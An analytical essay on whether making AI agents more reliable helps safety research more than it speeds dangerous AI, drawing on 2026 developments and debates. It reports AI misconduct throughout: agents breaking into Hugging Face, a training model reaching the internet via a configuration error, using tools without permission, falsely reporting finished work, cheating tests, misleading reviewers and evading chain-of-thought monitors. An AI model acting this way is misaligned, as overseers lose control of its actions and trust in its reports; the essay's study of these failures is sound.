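OpenAI held back its models several times in 2026, which allows a partial test of Dai's premise. In July its agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cited that incident and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might meet the company's "critical" threshold for cyberattack ability. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned training run on hold while it did smaller-scale training and tests.

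On 20 September an OpenAI model in training exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

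OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026), OpenAI had designed the model to work more independently and to keep going when it met an obstacle. In tests, it sometimes tried to use a tool or service without permission. It was also more likely than its predecessor to mislead users about what it had done.

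A major developer gave these failures, which reliability researchers try to fix, as its reason for not releasing a model. That is good evidence that leaders sometimes wait because of a visible problem. It also complicates the critics' case, because reliability work can create reasons to wait as well as remove them. Persistence on long tasks, one of the things the developers were trying to improve, contributed to the failure that caused the delay.

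The delay was short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after it scrapped the earlier version, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). GPT-6.1 had been planned for October, so customers waited 17 to 47 days longer for a new model, and they may have got a better one than GPT-6.1.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 despite finding several weaknesses in it. According to the company's safety documentation, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested. In some tests, it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts.

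If Dai's argument is right, we would expect roughly this sequence, in which the company fixes what had stopped the release and subtler problems remain. But OpenAI knew about the subtler problems and published them, so the release also supports the readers who said that companies deploy with known problems. OpenAI may have judged these weaknesses mild, or trusted its other safeguards to contain them. It's unclear from the documentation whether it would have waited if the results on the same tests had been worse.

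Delaying a release also doesn't necessarily delay research. According to Origo, OpenAI may use the base of GPT-6.1 for further training, so shelving the finished model may not have slowed the next one. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI had already been using the GPT-6.2 models internally. If the feedback loop between agents and AI research runs mainly on models inside the laboratories, keeping a model from customers costs the company revenue but hardly affects the loop. It may not prevent a catastrophe either, since one could begin during training or testing, as a reader of Dai's post pointed out.

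The training pauses, which lasted about 25 days in total, come closer to what critics want to preserve. If a safety team had prevented both incidents, OpenAI's strongest models might have arrived up to 25 days sooner, which is comparable to the 13 days to a month estimated earlier for a 10% gain in research effort. The effect on AI progress as a whole was probably much smaller, because competitors didn't stop and OpenAI's researchers quickly moved most of the computing power freed by an August restriction to other models.

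Preventing the incidents might also have prevented some safety work. OpenAI used the August pause to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. The Insider reports that a monitoring model detected the September incident, and that OpenAI has since built Control Room, a system that can stop a model anywhere in its research infrastructure within 35 seconds. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, which slows its releases. The visible failures appear to have led to both delays and new safeguards, but they also included a real break-in at another company.

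Fixing failures can also raise the standard for later models. Origo reports that GPT-6 Astra respected more safety limits than GPT-5.6 Sol, but that GPT-6.1 did worse than Astra on some of these measures. If OpenAI compares each model with the one before, Astra's improvement made it more likely to reject GPT-6.1. A fix that speeds up one release would then give the company a reason to delay the next. One shelved model isn't enough to show whether OpenAI decides this way, but a record of which test results have and have not delayed releases would be.

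By late November, some people at the laboratories wanted more than the next fix before going ahead. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports on an Axios investigation that interviewed more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. They described unreleased models that were more capable and harder to control, and a debate about whether to keep future models inside the laboratories or stop training stronger ones. Anthropic said it had delayed one stage of training to improve safety, and that keeping a system in-house doesn't remove the risk.

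On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for a limit on the most powerful systems until people have reliable ways to control them. Under such a rule, developers could not justify building a stronger agent just because the current one kept to its permissions on today's tasks, so reliability fixes would remove less of the reason to wait. Neither company had committed to a general halt.

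## Whether dependable agents help safety research more than capabilities research

Reliability work can bring powerful AI closer by speeding up research, raising sales and removing reasons for delay. The strongest argument for doing it despite this is that safety research needs dependable agents more than capabilities research does. If so, unreliable agents slow protective technology more than dangerous technology, and making them more reliable would narrow the gap between the two.

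### What one user saw

Ryan Greenblatt made this argument for Redwood Research in April 2026, based mostly on his own work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He often gives agents very large tasks that are hard to check and leaves them to run unattended. He thinks this makes bad behaviour more common and easier to notice, and that someone working closely with an agent on ordinary programming would see much less of it. Others told him about similar problems, though some said OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, was less prone to them. His account is still one user's experience, and he couldn't always tell dishonesty from lack of skill.

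Opus 4.5 regularly stopped early on large, loosely specified tasks and reported that it had finished. Greenblatt once asked it to restructure a program so that he could interrupt it at various points. The agent wrote new versions of most functions but left the program running the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested hadn't changed, and the agent described the old code in its report as kept for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had made the change, it said it hadn't.

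Agents usually answered such questions honestly but didn't volunteer the information. One agent ran a script to set up some new computers and got error messages showing that the script had failed, but told Greenblatt the job was done. He discovered the failure when he tried to use the machines.

To keep agents working, Greenblatt gave them a checklist and had his software block them from quitting until they wrote a sentence saying the whole list was complete. Sometimes they wrote it when it was false. They also blamed time limits that didn't exist. Opus 4.6 left fewer tasks badly incomplete, which Greenblatt attributes mostly to its ability to work with more text at once, but he saw it cheat more. On some kinds of very hard task, it cheated well over half the time. He had started giving agents different work at about the time he switched models, so the comparison between the models is unreliable.

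Greenblatt also had agents review each other's work, which helped most on fairly simple tasks. Agents that set up their own reviewers sometimes wrote instructions that led to a mild review. Some reports convinced reviewers that failed work had succeeded, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told the reviewer what kind of cheating to look for. Runs that cheated got less done but looked better, so reviewers could misjudge real progress. In the formula for checkers, a persuasive report raises f, the share of wrong results that the checker passes. Greenblatt's fixes for particular faults solved about 80% of one problem and about 50% of another, and they relied on his own judgement of what was going wrong.

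The file-review test by Smyth and colleagues supports part of his account, but they could count misleading reports only because they had a record of every file the agent opened. Misleading reports are much harder to count when they concern research that experts struggle to judge, because the tester needs to know what a truthful report would say.

### Why safety research would suffer more

A capabilities researcher can train a model with a new method and see whether its benchmark scores rise, so they will usually notice if a careless agent suggested a bad method. Much safety research has no comparable test. For example, researchers can't directly test whether a training method that makes today's agents honest would also keep a far more capable system honest, because they don't have that system. Experts also disagree about the arguments, so a persuasive but wrong answer from an agent could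 mislead researchers for a long time.

In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, Alex Mallen uses "Potemkin work" to mean work that looks good but is poor. He is concerned with AI systems whose main motive is to perform well in training and evaluations, so they try to do well only where someone might check. Because laboratories can check capabilities research by experiment, Mallen thinks such systems could take over all of it while their work on safety and strategy was still too poor to speed up those fields much. Developers who mistook the poor work for good work would also go ahead too confidently.

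Greenblatt thinks the extra harm to safety research is modest so far and will grow as companies fix the failures that matter most to customers. If careless agents waste much of their ability, safety researchers also have to wait for more capable agents to get the same amount of help. Those agents are more dangerous, because the risk that a system secretly works against its developers, and the damage it could do, depend mainly on its underlying ability.

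The harm would be greatest once people hand safety research over to AI systems, as Greenblatt expects. The first systems to take over would have to judge whether their successors were safe, which is among the hardest things to check. If they did this well, each generation could make the next one safer, but if their judgements only looked good, they could pass their errors on to systems that people were even less able to supervise. At the start of 2025 Greenblatt thought the main problem at this stage might be blatant cheating. He now thinks it is more likely to be poor work that looks good.

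Mallen also notes that careless agents could help people who want to make AI safe by slowing its development while humans do the necessary research. The carelessness would delay powerful AI, though the delay would have to outweigh the harm from a less informed public. He thinks the skills needed for hard-to-check research are plausibly the ones that would set off a rapid feedback loop in AI capabilities. He adds that making agents less careless might also make them more likely to develop ambitious long-term goals.

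### Which failures customers will pay to fix

Greenblatt expected companies to fix much of what he saw. He gave about a 70% chance that within a year the behaviour would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer one of the main obstacles to using agents, and about a 45% chance that it would be virtually gone. These forecasts are for tasks as hard for the agents of April 2027 as his tasks were for Opus 4.6, because agents misbehave most near the limit of their ability. He was more confident that agents would stop quitting early than that they would stop overselling their work.

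He thought similar misbehaviour was very likely to persist on the work that is hardest to check, where experts often disagree and checking an answer takes almost as much effort as producing it. Companies need dependable agents for their own research, but they could get them in several ways, with different results for safety:

- They could collect good training data for capabilities tasks that are fairly easy to verify. Safety research might then hardly improve, except where it resembles ordinary machine-learning work.
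- They could make agents extremely good at raising scores that are easy to measure and put up with poor work elsewhere. This wouldn't help hard-to-check safety research at all.
- They could develop better ways of supervising agents on work where experts largely agree. This would help with parts of safety research, but not enough for people to hand all of it over.
- They could find general methods that make good behaviour on easy tasks carry over to hard ones. Greenblatt thinks this would mostly or fully solve the problem, unless the agents were deliberately working against their developers.

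This distinction helps determine whether a safety researcher's work would have been done anyway. Companies will soon fix failures that annoy customers, but failures on hard-to-check work may stay unfixed for years, and fixing them would bring in less revenue. Greenblatt therefore thinks safety researchers should focus on making agents useful for conceptual research, though he isn't very confident.

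Evidence since April is mixed. According to Greenblatt, Anthropic's documentation showed that Claude Mythos Preview cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks despite clear instructions not to, about as often as earlier models. In a later assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic found that biased reasoning had decreased across its production models over time, and tentatively attributed this to changes in training. It also said that its pre-release audits had not warned it of misalignment that severe.

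### Demski's case for a common interest

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025) that safety and capabilities researchers share an interest in reducing "slop". His main concern is AI output that is more convincing than correct. He drew on John Wentworth's claim that the most likely route to catastrophe begins when a laboratory asks an early powerful AI system how to keep a much stronger one safe, rather than when an AI system plots against people. In this scenario, the answer looks right, but the staff can't test it without building the stronger system, and when they build it, the safety method doesn't work.

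Demski had seen a small version of this in his own research. When he asked models for new mathematical proofs, one step would assume what it was supposed to prove. Claude 3.5 was the first model whose proofs fooled him for a while, and he took longer to find the errors in proofs by OpenAI's o1. Both models date from 2024. For mathematics, he suggests asking for a proof that a program can verify. But no program can verify that a theorem captures what people mean by a safe system.

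Demski proposed that safety researchers work on making models more coherent. A coherent model uses what it knows wherever it applies, corrects its mistakes instead of defending them, and recognises the limits of its knowledge. He expected this work to speed up AI in general but thought it might be worth publishing anyway, since laboratories were racing ahead regardless and would make fewer mistakes with better tools. In his example, researchers discover how to make models apply their knowledge consistently. If they keep the method secret, a model two years later persuades the laboratories to adopt inadequate safety measures, and humanity dies out soon afterwards. If they publish it, AI advances faster, but the later model assesses its own safety proposals realistically.

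### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, answered that an AI that produces slop is just an AI that doesn't work very well. On this view, reducing slop makes AI more powerful. If the work brings both useful research assistants and dangerous AI six months closer, safety researchers could get the same benefit by hibernating for six months and waking up to better tools, which nobody thinks would help.

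Byrnes also doubted that slop would cause the catastrophe. He argued that developers can build a superintelligence by trial and error but can't make one safe that way, so he expected them to be able to build one before they knew how to make it safe. If an AI assistant failed to solve the safety problem, he expected developers to go ahead whether it had given a convincing wrong answer or admitted that it didn't know.

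Another participant in the discussion had a more favourable trade in mind, in which research agents come three days closer for every day that dangerous AI does. An example shows how much this ratio matters. Suppose useful research agents are 30 months away and dangerous AI is 42 months away. If safety researchers work at their normal pace until the agents arrive and three times as fast afterwards, they complete 30 months' worth of research before the agents arrive and 36 months' worth afterwards, or 66 in total. If reliability work brings both dates six months closer, the total falls to 60. If it brings the agents six months closer and dangerous AI only two months closer, the total rises to 72.

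More generally, if agents make safety research m times as fast, bringing them h months closer at the cost of bringing dangerous AI d months closer adds to the total when:

d / h < 1 − 1/m

If agents triple the pace of research, getting them sooner helps safety on balance if dangerous AI arrives less than two days earlier for every three days sooner we get the agents. If they make research only 1.5 times as fast, the limit falls to one day for every three. If both dates move by the same amount, no speed-up is large enough to produce a net benefit.

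Byrnes thought that both dates would move equally. In his view, the main obstacle to dangerous superintelligence is that AI can't yet form a coherent and correct understanding of any complex subject, and Demski wants to improve much the same ability. The dates could move by different amounts only if a second obstacle stood between a coherent AI and a dangerous one, and that obstacle shrank with time. Otherwise the interval between the two would be the same whether coherent AI arrived tomorrow or in 20 years.

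Computing power is the obvious candidate for the second obstacle, but Byrnes thinks the world already has far more than a superintelligence would need. He would therefore leave the problem to capabilities researchers and do other useful things in the meantime. He agreed that some tools help safety without removing the main obstacle to danger, such as software that explains jargon to LessWrong readers, but he didn't think reducing slop was in that category.

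### Improvements that might favour safety

OpenAI quickly reused the computing power that its August security rules freed, which suggests that experiments there were waiting for chips. This gives some support to the idea that computing power is a second obstacle. Conceptual safety research needs few chips, so an agent that could reason well about hard-to-check arguments would help it immediately, while many capabilities projects would still be waiting for computing power. But Byrnes's claim was about what a superintelligence would need. If laboratories are short of chips because their methods are inefficient, better agents might find more efficient ones.

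Honest reporting is probably the improvement most likely to favour safety. In the earlier example of delegated research, an agent that succeeded half the time made the work 1.1 times as fast when reviewers missed 30% of its failures, and 1.7 times as fast when they caught every failure. An agent that admitted its failures would make the work 1.7 times as fast without being any better at research. Honest reporting adds almost nothing where a benchmark already catches the failures. It therefore helps most with work that no program can score, which is probably a larger part of safety research than of capabilities research. Capabilities researchers would benefit too, because decisions about which AI designs to pursue are also hard to check.

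Developers could also train agents directly on safety research, and Mallen suggests doing this with better-graded safety tasks towards the end of training. He expects agents that are mainly trying to score well to adapt to new standards after only a little training, because they mostly need to learn what gets rewarded. If developers have always been honest with an agent about how they score its work, describing the new standard in its instructions might be enough. Much of the improvement could then be limited to safety research. But someone still has to recognise good safety research to reward it.

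Demski relied less on such differences in speed than on preventing mistakes. He pictured the limit of an AI system's abilities as a cliff or a slope. A system that extrapolates badly does very well on tasks people can easily test but fails abruptly just beyond them. People assume that its competence continues, and the system may too. The abilities of a system that extrapolates better fall away gradually, which gives people a chance to notice. Demski accepted that these abilities would also grow faster. He compared improving extrapolation to giving a reckless teenager shoes that make them run faster but also help them see a cliff in time.

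Another reader objected that people would use better agents to speed up safety and capabilities research equally, leaving the same gap and less time. The reader also thought that leaders who wanted reasons for confidence could already find plenty. Demski conceded that his position depends partly on whether it helps for an AI system to say "I don't know" when asked whether it is safe to proceed. He agreed that if laboratories would ignore that answer, it would be a bad idea to share almost anything with them that improves capabilities. OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 doesn't settle whether they would, since it shelved one Astra model and then released the next with known weaknesses.

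Demski's argument also assumes that early systems won't be secretly working against people. A scheming system that became more coherent would be better at scheming, and he said that work on making systems more coherent must not greatly raise the chance of scheming.

### Agents that already do safety research

Agents began to do some kinds of safety research on their own in 2026. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a test on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people who have to supervise systems smarter than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model did no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 means it did as well as it would have if trained on correct answers.

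Two researchers spent seven days adjusting the most promising known methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method scored 0.94 on mathematics tasks it had not been designed for, but only 0.47 on coding tasks. When Anthropic applied it to Claude Sonnet 4 in its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement, although it tested only that one method and scored it in a simple way. The agents also tried to game the test. One noticed that the most common answer to each mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. The researchers caught and disqualified such entries.

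In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner published a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users against the evidence) and susceptibility to jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They repeatedly proposed a training method, trained a small model with it for about 30 minutes, and received its scores on three to five benchmarks. The evaluation rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general ability.

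The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. The methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the failures, the study compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who had up to eight hours each to propose methods. The agents overtook the best human proposal after 6.4 hours on average. But the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, and luck somewhat inflates the agents' result because it was the best of about 150 attempts. On deception, Anthropic reported that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score and the human proposals closed 20%. Both figures are averages, and the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

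The check on general ability was also loose, since it would catch only drops of more than roughly 11 to 13 points. The winning methods lowered the models' scores on an instruction-following test in all ten cases. Following instructions is part of being reliable, so these methods may have made the models a little less dependable.

In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, before it had received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Within about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a method that used only about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on a simulated audit of the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8 closed 72%. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the gains from their methods would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

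All these tasks had a score that a program or another model could produce quickly. Anthropic chose weak-to-strong supervision partly because it had a single objective measure of success, and Chen and colleagues wanted to use benchmarks instead of fallible human judgement to decide whether a fix worked. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) also had an agent reduce measurable failures, including sycophancy and political bias. These results show that agents can speed up the parts of safety research that most resemble capabilities research. They are weak evidence about work that nobody can score, where Greenblatt and Demski see the danger.

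The agents didn't have to be very dependable to get these results. They could make many bad attempts at about $4 an hour each, because the evaluation filtered them out. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that re-ran the same method to get a higher score by luck, and none of those attempts became a reported result. Better reliability would help this kind of research less than it would help work without a score.

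Anthropic hopes that agents' progress on clear-cut research will help them with less clear-cut research. If agents found much better ways for a weak supervisor to train a strong model, developers could use those methods to train agents to judge such research. The failed trial on Claude Sonnet 4 suggests that a high score on small models will not be enough.

### Which research speeds up first

*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that AI will make most areas of capabilities research ten times faster before it does the same for safety research. The forecast is based on the same point about feedback and on the judgement that capabilities research depends more on engineering than on new insights. It was produced with about a week's thought and a highly uncertain model.

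Capabilities research may lose some of its advantage as agents improve. When an agent can work for a week, testing it on week-long tasks takes a week, unless developers find a quicker test that predicts the same result. Safety research faces a similar difficulty. Chen and colleagues expect some harder failures to appear only when agents work for days, so finding them reliably could take many long runs. They worry that safety will then improve more slowly than capabilities.

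The earlier example of delegated research can illustrate the effect of unequal speed-ups. Suppose dangerous AI and an adequate safety plan would each take five years of unassisted research. People can delegate half of capabilities research but only a fifth of safety research, because they can't check the rest, and agents succeed on 95% of delegated tasks. The table's first row shows the result, and the other two show what happens if reliability work then makes agents dependable on hard-to-check tasks.

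| Share of capabilities research delegated | Share of safety research delegated | Dangerous AI arrives after | Safety plan is ready after | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | A fifth | 2.9 years | 4.2 years | 1.3 years |
| Half | Half | 2.9 years | 2.9 years | None |
| Three-quarters | Half | 1.8 years | 2.9 years | 1.1 years |

If people can delegate more of safety research only, the gap closes and dangerous AI arrives no sooner. If they can also delegate more of capabilities research, the gap shrinks by about two and a half months, but dangerous AI arrives more than a year earlier. Byrnes expects something closer to the second outcome. The difference depends on how much of capabilities research people now keep for themselves because it is hard to check, rather than because it needs better ideas or more chips.

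Companies could affect how much each field benefits by choosing who gets the better agents. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* recommends giving safety researchers access first and building more benchmarks and research tools for them. In the third row, a six-month head start for safety researchers would narrow the gap by about two months.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, doubts that anyone can rely on such a sequence. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), he predicts there will be no clear interval between AI that can do expert research and the widespread use of powerful agents. He expects AI to help safety researchers a great deal, but capabilities researchers too. He also thinks safety will need many layers of protection, some of which people must build in advance, so a late surge of automated research couldn't supply them all. He proposes that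 developers instead devote a fixed and sufficiently large share of computing power to safety at all times. Safety research would then benefit from every improvement to agents, including those companies make for commercial reasons.

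## What a day of acceleration costs

Even if dependable agents help safety research more than capabilities research, they can do harm overall if the time lost to faster AI progress matters more than that help. In July 2023 Paul Christiano argued that, for agents, speeding up AI progress by a day might do almost no harm. He was defending the evaluation team that later became METR and the publication of what agents could and couldn't do, which some safety researchers feared would draw money into building them.

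### Days that come back

Christiano reasoned that companies were spending billions of dollars on larger language models, and that if they were spending only millions on turning those models into agents, many easy improvements to agents remained to be found. Finding one early speeds up AI now. But it leaves fewer to find once companies spend much more on agents, so AI then advances more slowly than it would have.

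Let r be the number of days that come back later for each day of acceleration now, and let v be the value of one of those later days, measured in today's days. The net value of speeding up AI by one day is:

r × v − 1

The 1 represents the day lost now. Christiano guessed that r was 0.5 and that a day would be worth about twice as much once AI systems are very powerful, because far more people will be working on the risks and will be able to study failures in systems like the ones they fear. With those guesses, 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0, so the acceleration causes no net loss.

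He was sympathetic to any r from 0 to 0.9. Acceleration breaks even when v = 1/r.

| r | Net value if v = 2 | Net value if v = 4 | Break-even v |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −2 | −3 | None |
| 0 | −1 | −1 | None |
| 0.25 | −0.5 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 1.11 |

A v of 4 is plausible for policy. Christiano thought one extra day for policy work in 2023 was far better than two extra days a few years earlier, and he expected the value of an extra day to double several more times.

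The first row covers a case Christiano mentioned in a footnote. If everything that drives AI progress sped up by a day, powerful AI would arrive exactly a day sooner and no time would come back, so r must average zero across all the drivers. Because r is positive for neglected drivers, which are easy to expand later, it must be negative for some heavily funded ones, where each day gained now takes away additional days later. He thought r was probably positive for all software progress and well below zero for making more or better chips. If r is negative, a high v makes acceleration worse, because the extra days lost are the valuable ones.

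Another footnote is about the work of AI systems themselves, which will do much of the safety research near the end. That seems to make late days more valuable, but the systems will also do capabilities research, which makes it harder to get time back. If agents make both kinds of research three times as fast, v triples, r falls to a third, and r × v stays the same. The product changes only if one field speeds up more than the other. With the earlier example's speed-ups of 1.74 times for capabilities research and 1.2 times for safety research, r × v would fall from 1 to 0.69, so each day of acceleration would cost about 0.3 days.

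Christiano tentatively guessed that better agents were good on balance, but he strongly discouraged speeding them up as a way to improve safety. Capabilities researchers were already looking for the same improvements, so he thought a safety researcher's effort would achieve little.

### Whether agents are a safer design

Christiano's guess also depended on the claim that agents are an unusually safe way to build powerful AI. He had in mind programs such as AutoGPT, which has a language model split a goal into steps and then carries them out with tools or further calls to the model. People can read the steps, and the model chooses ones that a person would approve of. Such an agent can also reach a given level of ability with a weaker model. He thought this made hidden aims less likely, because he linked that danger to the complexity of whatever developers train as a single unit.

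Oliver Habryka disputed this claim, though he thought that sharing information about models' abilities was probably still good. He expected developers to improve agents with end-to-end reinforcement learning on complicated tasks, which would move more of the planning inside the model. He considered this among the worst ways for AI to develop because such agents would be hard to audit. Christiano replied that such training would make at most a marginal difference, probably smaller than RLHF had. He offered to bet that step-by-step reasoning and tool use would have a growing advantage over quick answers.

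Habryka was closer to how companies trained agents by 2026, largely with reinforcement learning on long tasks. *We need to RL less*, a 2026 post, says developers prefer tasks at the edge of a model's ability, where it probably fails on a single try but succeeds at least once in 64. The post attributes reward hacking to this training, on the theory that a model under so much strain must care only about its score to succeed. It suggests using tasks that a model passes in about four tries instead.

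One reader doubted that companies would accept the loss of ability. This reader had asked an Anthropic model about a video game mechanic that nobody had explained online, and the model found the game's decompiled source code, got around a download limit and worked out the answer from 84 megabytes of it. Another reader pointed out that nobody had compared training on hard tasks with training on a larger number of easier ones. A laboratory could train two copies of a model to the same ability, one each way, and count how often each cheats.

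Christiano was less accurate about reward hacking. He thought agents might become as useful as people before any serious reward hacking appeared, because nobody would have to give them the measurable goals that encourage it. By 2026, AISI had found cheating in every model it had checked, while agents were still failing at open-ended research.

He may have been right about the agents he described, but companies built a different kind. In the same discussion he favoured rewarding each action according to an overseer's judgement of it, whatever its consequences. Under that method, an overseer who reads the change will mark down an agent that passes a test by rewriting it, whereas a method that rewards only the result gives that agent full marks.

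Christiano was right that readable steps would stay important. In 2026 agents still reasoned in words, used ordinary software tools and passed work to other copies of themselves, which left steps that monitors could read. That protection may be weakening, since GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading such monitors in some tests.

Christiano's safety argument therefore supports some kinds of reliability work more than others. Engineers who add checks, retries and stopping rules outside the model get more out of a weaker model and leave a record that people can inspect. Longer reinforcement learning on final results puts more of the ability inside the model, so his argument gives little reason to think this approach is safer.

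### How much comes back in 2026

Christiano assumed that companies were neglecting agents when he put r at 0.5. By 2026 companies were investing heavily in agents and had large teams looking for the improvements that a few enthusiasts might have found in 2023.

The feedback loop between agents and AI research can push r below zero. In the earlier calculation, a lasting 10% gain in research effort brought powerful AI 13 days closer directly, and about 30 days closer once the improved models also contributed to research. Each day of direct acceleration then takes away another 1.3 days later, so r is −1.3. If v is 2, the total cost is 3.6 of today's days. If research responds to better models by 4% per point on the capability index instead of 9%, the total acceleration is only about 18 days instead of 30. Then r is −0.4 and the cost is 1.8 of today's days.

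Other effects raise r. Most of a safety team's lead disappears if companies would soon have made the same repair. Customers still withhold much of their work from agents, so some commercial overhang remains. Christiano also thought that buying up the available chips would give back some of the lost time, because the next increase in computing power would have to wait for more chip production. Extra sales of agents would have this effect if the money bought existing chips, but not if it paid for new factories.

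On balance, r is probably zero or lower for work that makes agents better at AI research. If so, the acceleration isn't good in itself at any value of v, and the work is justified only if the preparation it adds makes up for the loss. If r is zero, that loss is one of today's days for each day of acceleration.

### The case for buying time

People who build the most advanced models argued in 2026 that an extra day had become far more valuable than it was in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well, since the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology in bacteria. By September 2026, he thought, models provided almost endless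 evidence of what can go wrong, and an extra year or two before they reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

This is close to Christiano's reason for expecting later days to be worth more, but it makes the trade he had in mind less favorable. If the valuable period has already begun, speeding up AI gives up valuable days in exchange for later ones that may be no better. Suppose a day in 2026 is worth two days in 2023 and days after 2026 are worth no more than that. Then v has fallen to 1 or less, and acceleration can break even only if every lost day comes back. Christiano expected the value of policy work to keep rising, though, so v may still be above 1 for governments even if the value of a day has stopped rising for researchers.

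Amodei argued that the matter was urgent because AI progress had sped up sharply since the summer, driven mainly by AI helping to build its successors, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wanted to use the extra time from a slowdown for more careful operations, alignment, testing, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry needed to slow down.

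Employees had made a more cautious appeal in July, when 1,224 people at the leading companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. They warned that AI development might speed up beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces the text and a rough count that puts the signatories at nearly 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

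One commenter quoted by Mowshowitz had seen no point in slowing down until agents greatly sped up the best alignment researchers, and now believed an extra six months might decide the outcome. This supports placing a high value on each day now. But the same agents also speed up the research that makes those six months necessary, as Christiano's footnote implies.

The signatories wanted government help because a company that slows down alone can lose its lead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by continuing even if all would prefer to slow down together. Governments could already delay individual models, but doing so didn't set a common pace for the industry. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls,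 and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

By September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was writing that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI had paused some training by then, but in response to a break-in. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He described the delay as a precaution, and its main purposes were to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment.

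Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) also proposed a law with five elements, including risk assessments, independent evaluators inside the companies, and a waiting period before a company could use a significantly stronger model to improve its future models. The waiting period might be 60 to 90 days at first. According to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026), Anthropic would try a 14-day waiting period itself.

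### The case against delay

Delay also postpones the benefits of AI. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. Suppose, very generously, that powerful AI would prevent all of those deaths as soon as it arrived. Counting only people alive now, a year's delay would still be worthwhile if it cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by more than about 0.75 percentage points, for example from 20% to 19%.

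A short delay helps much less if the safety problem is very hard. Suppose researchers need between zero and two years more than they will get, with every length equally likely. Each extra day then raises their chance of being ready by about 0.14 percentage points. If the range is zero to 20 years, a day adds only 0.014 points. Someone who expects the problem to take decades should therefore care less about the few days lost to one reliability project, and more about whether the world can agree to stop for a long time.

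Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, thinks it will take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that the United States can't slow down for that long alone, because its lead over China is much shorter. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement. If China clearly refused, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to it.

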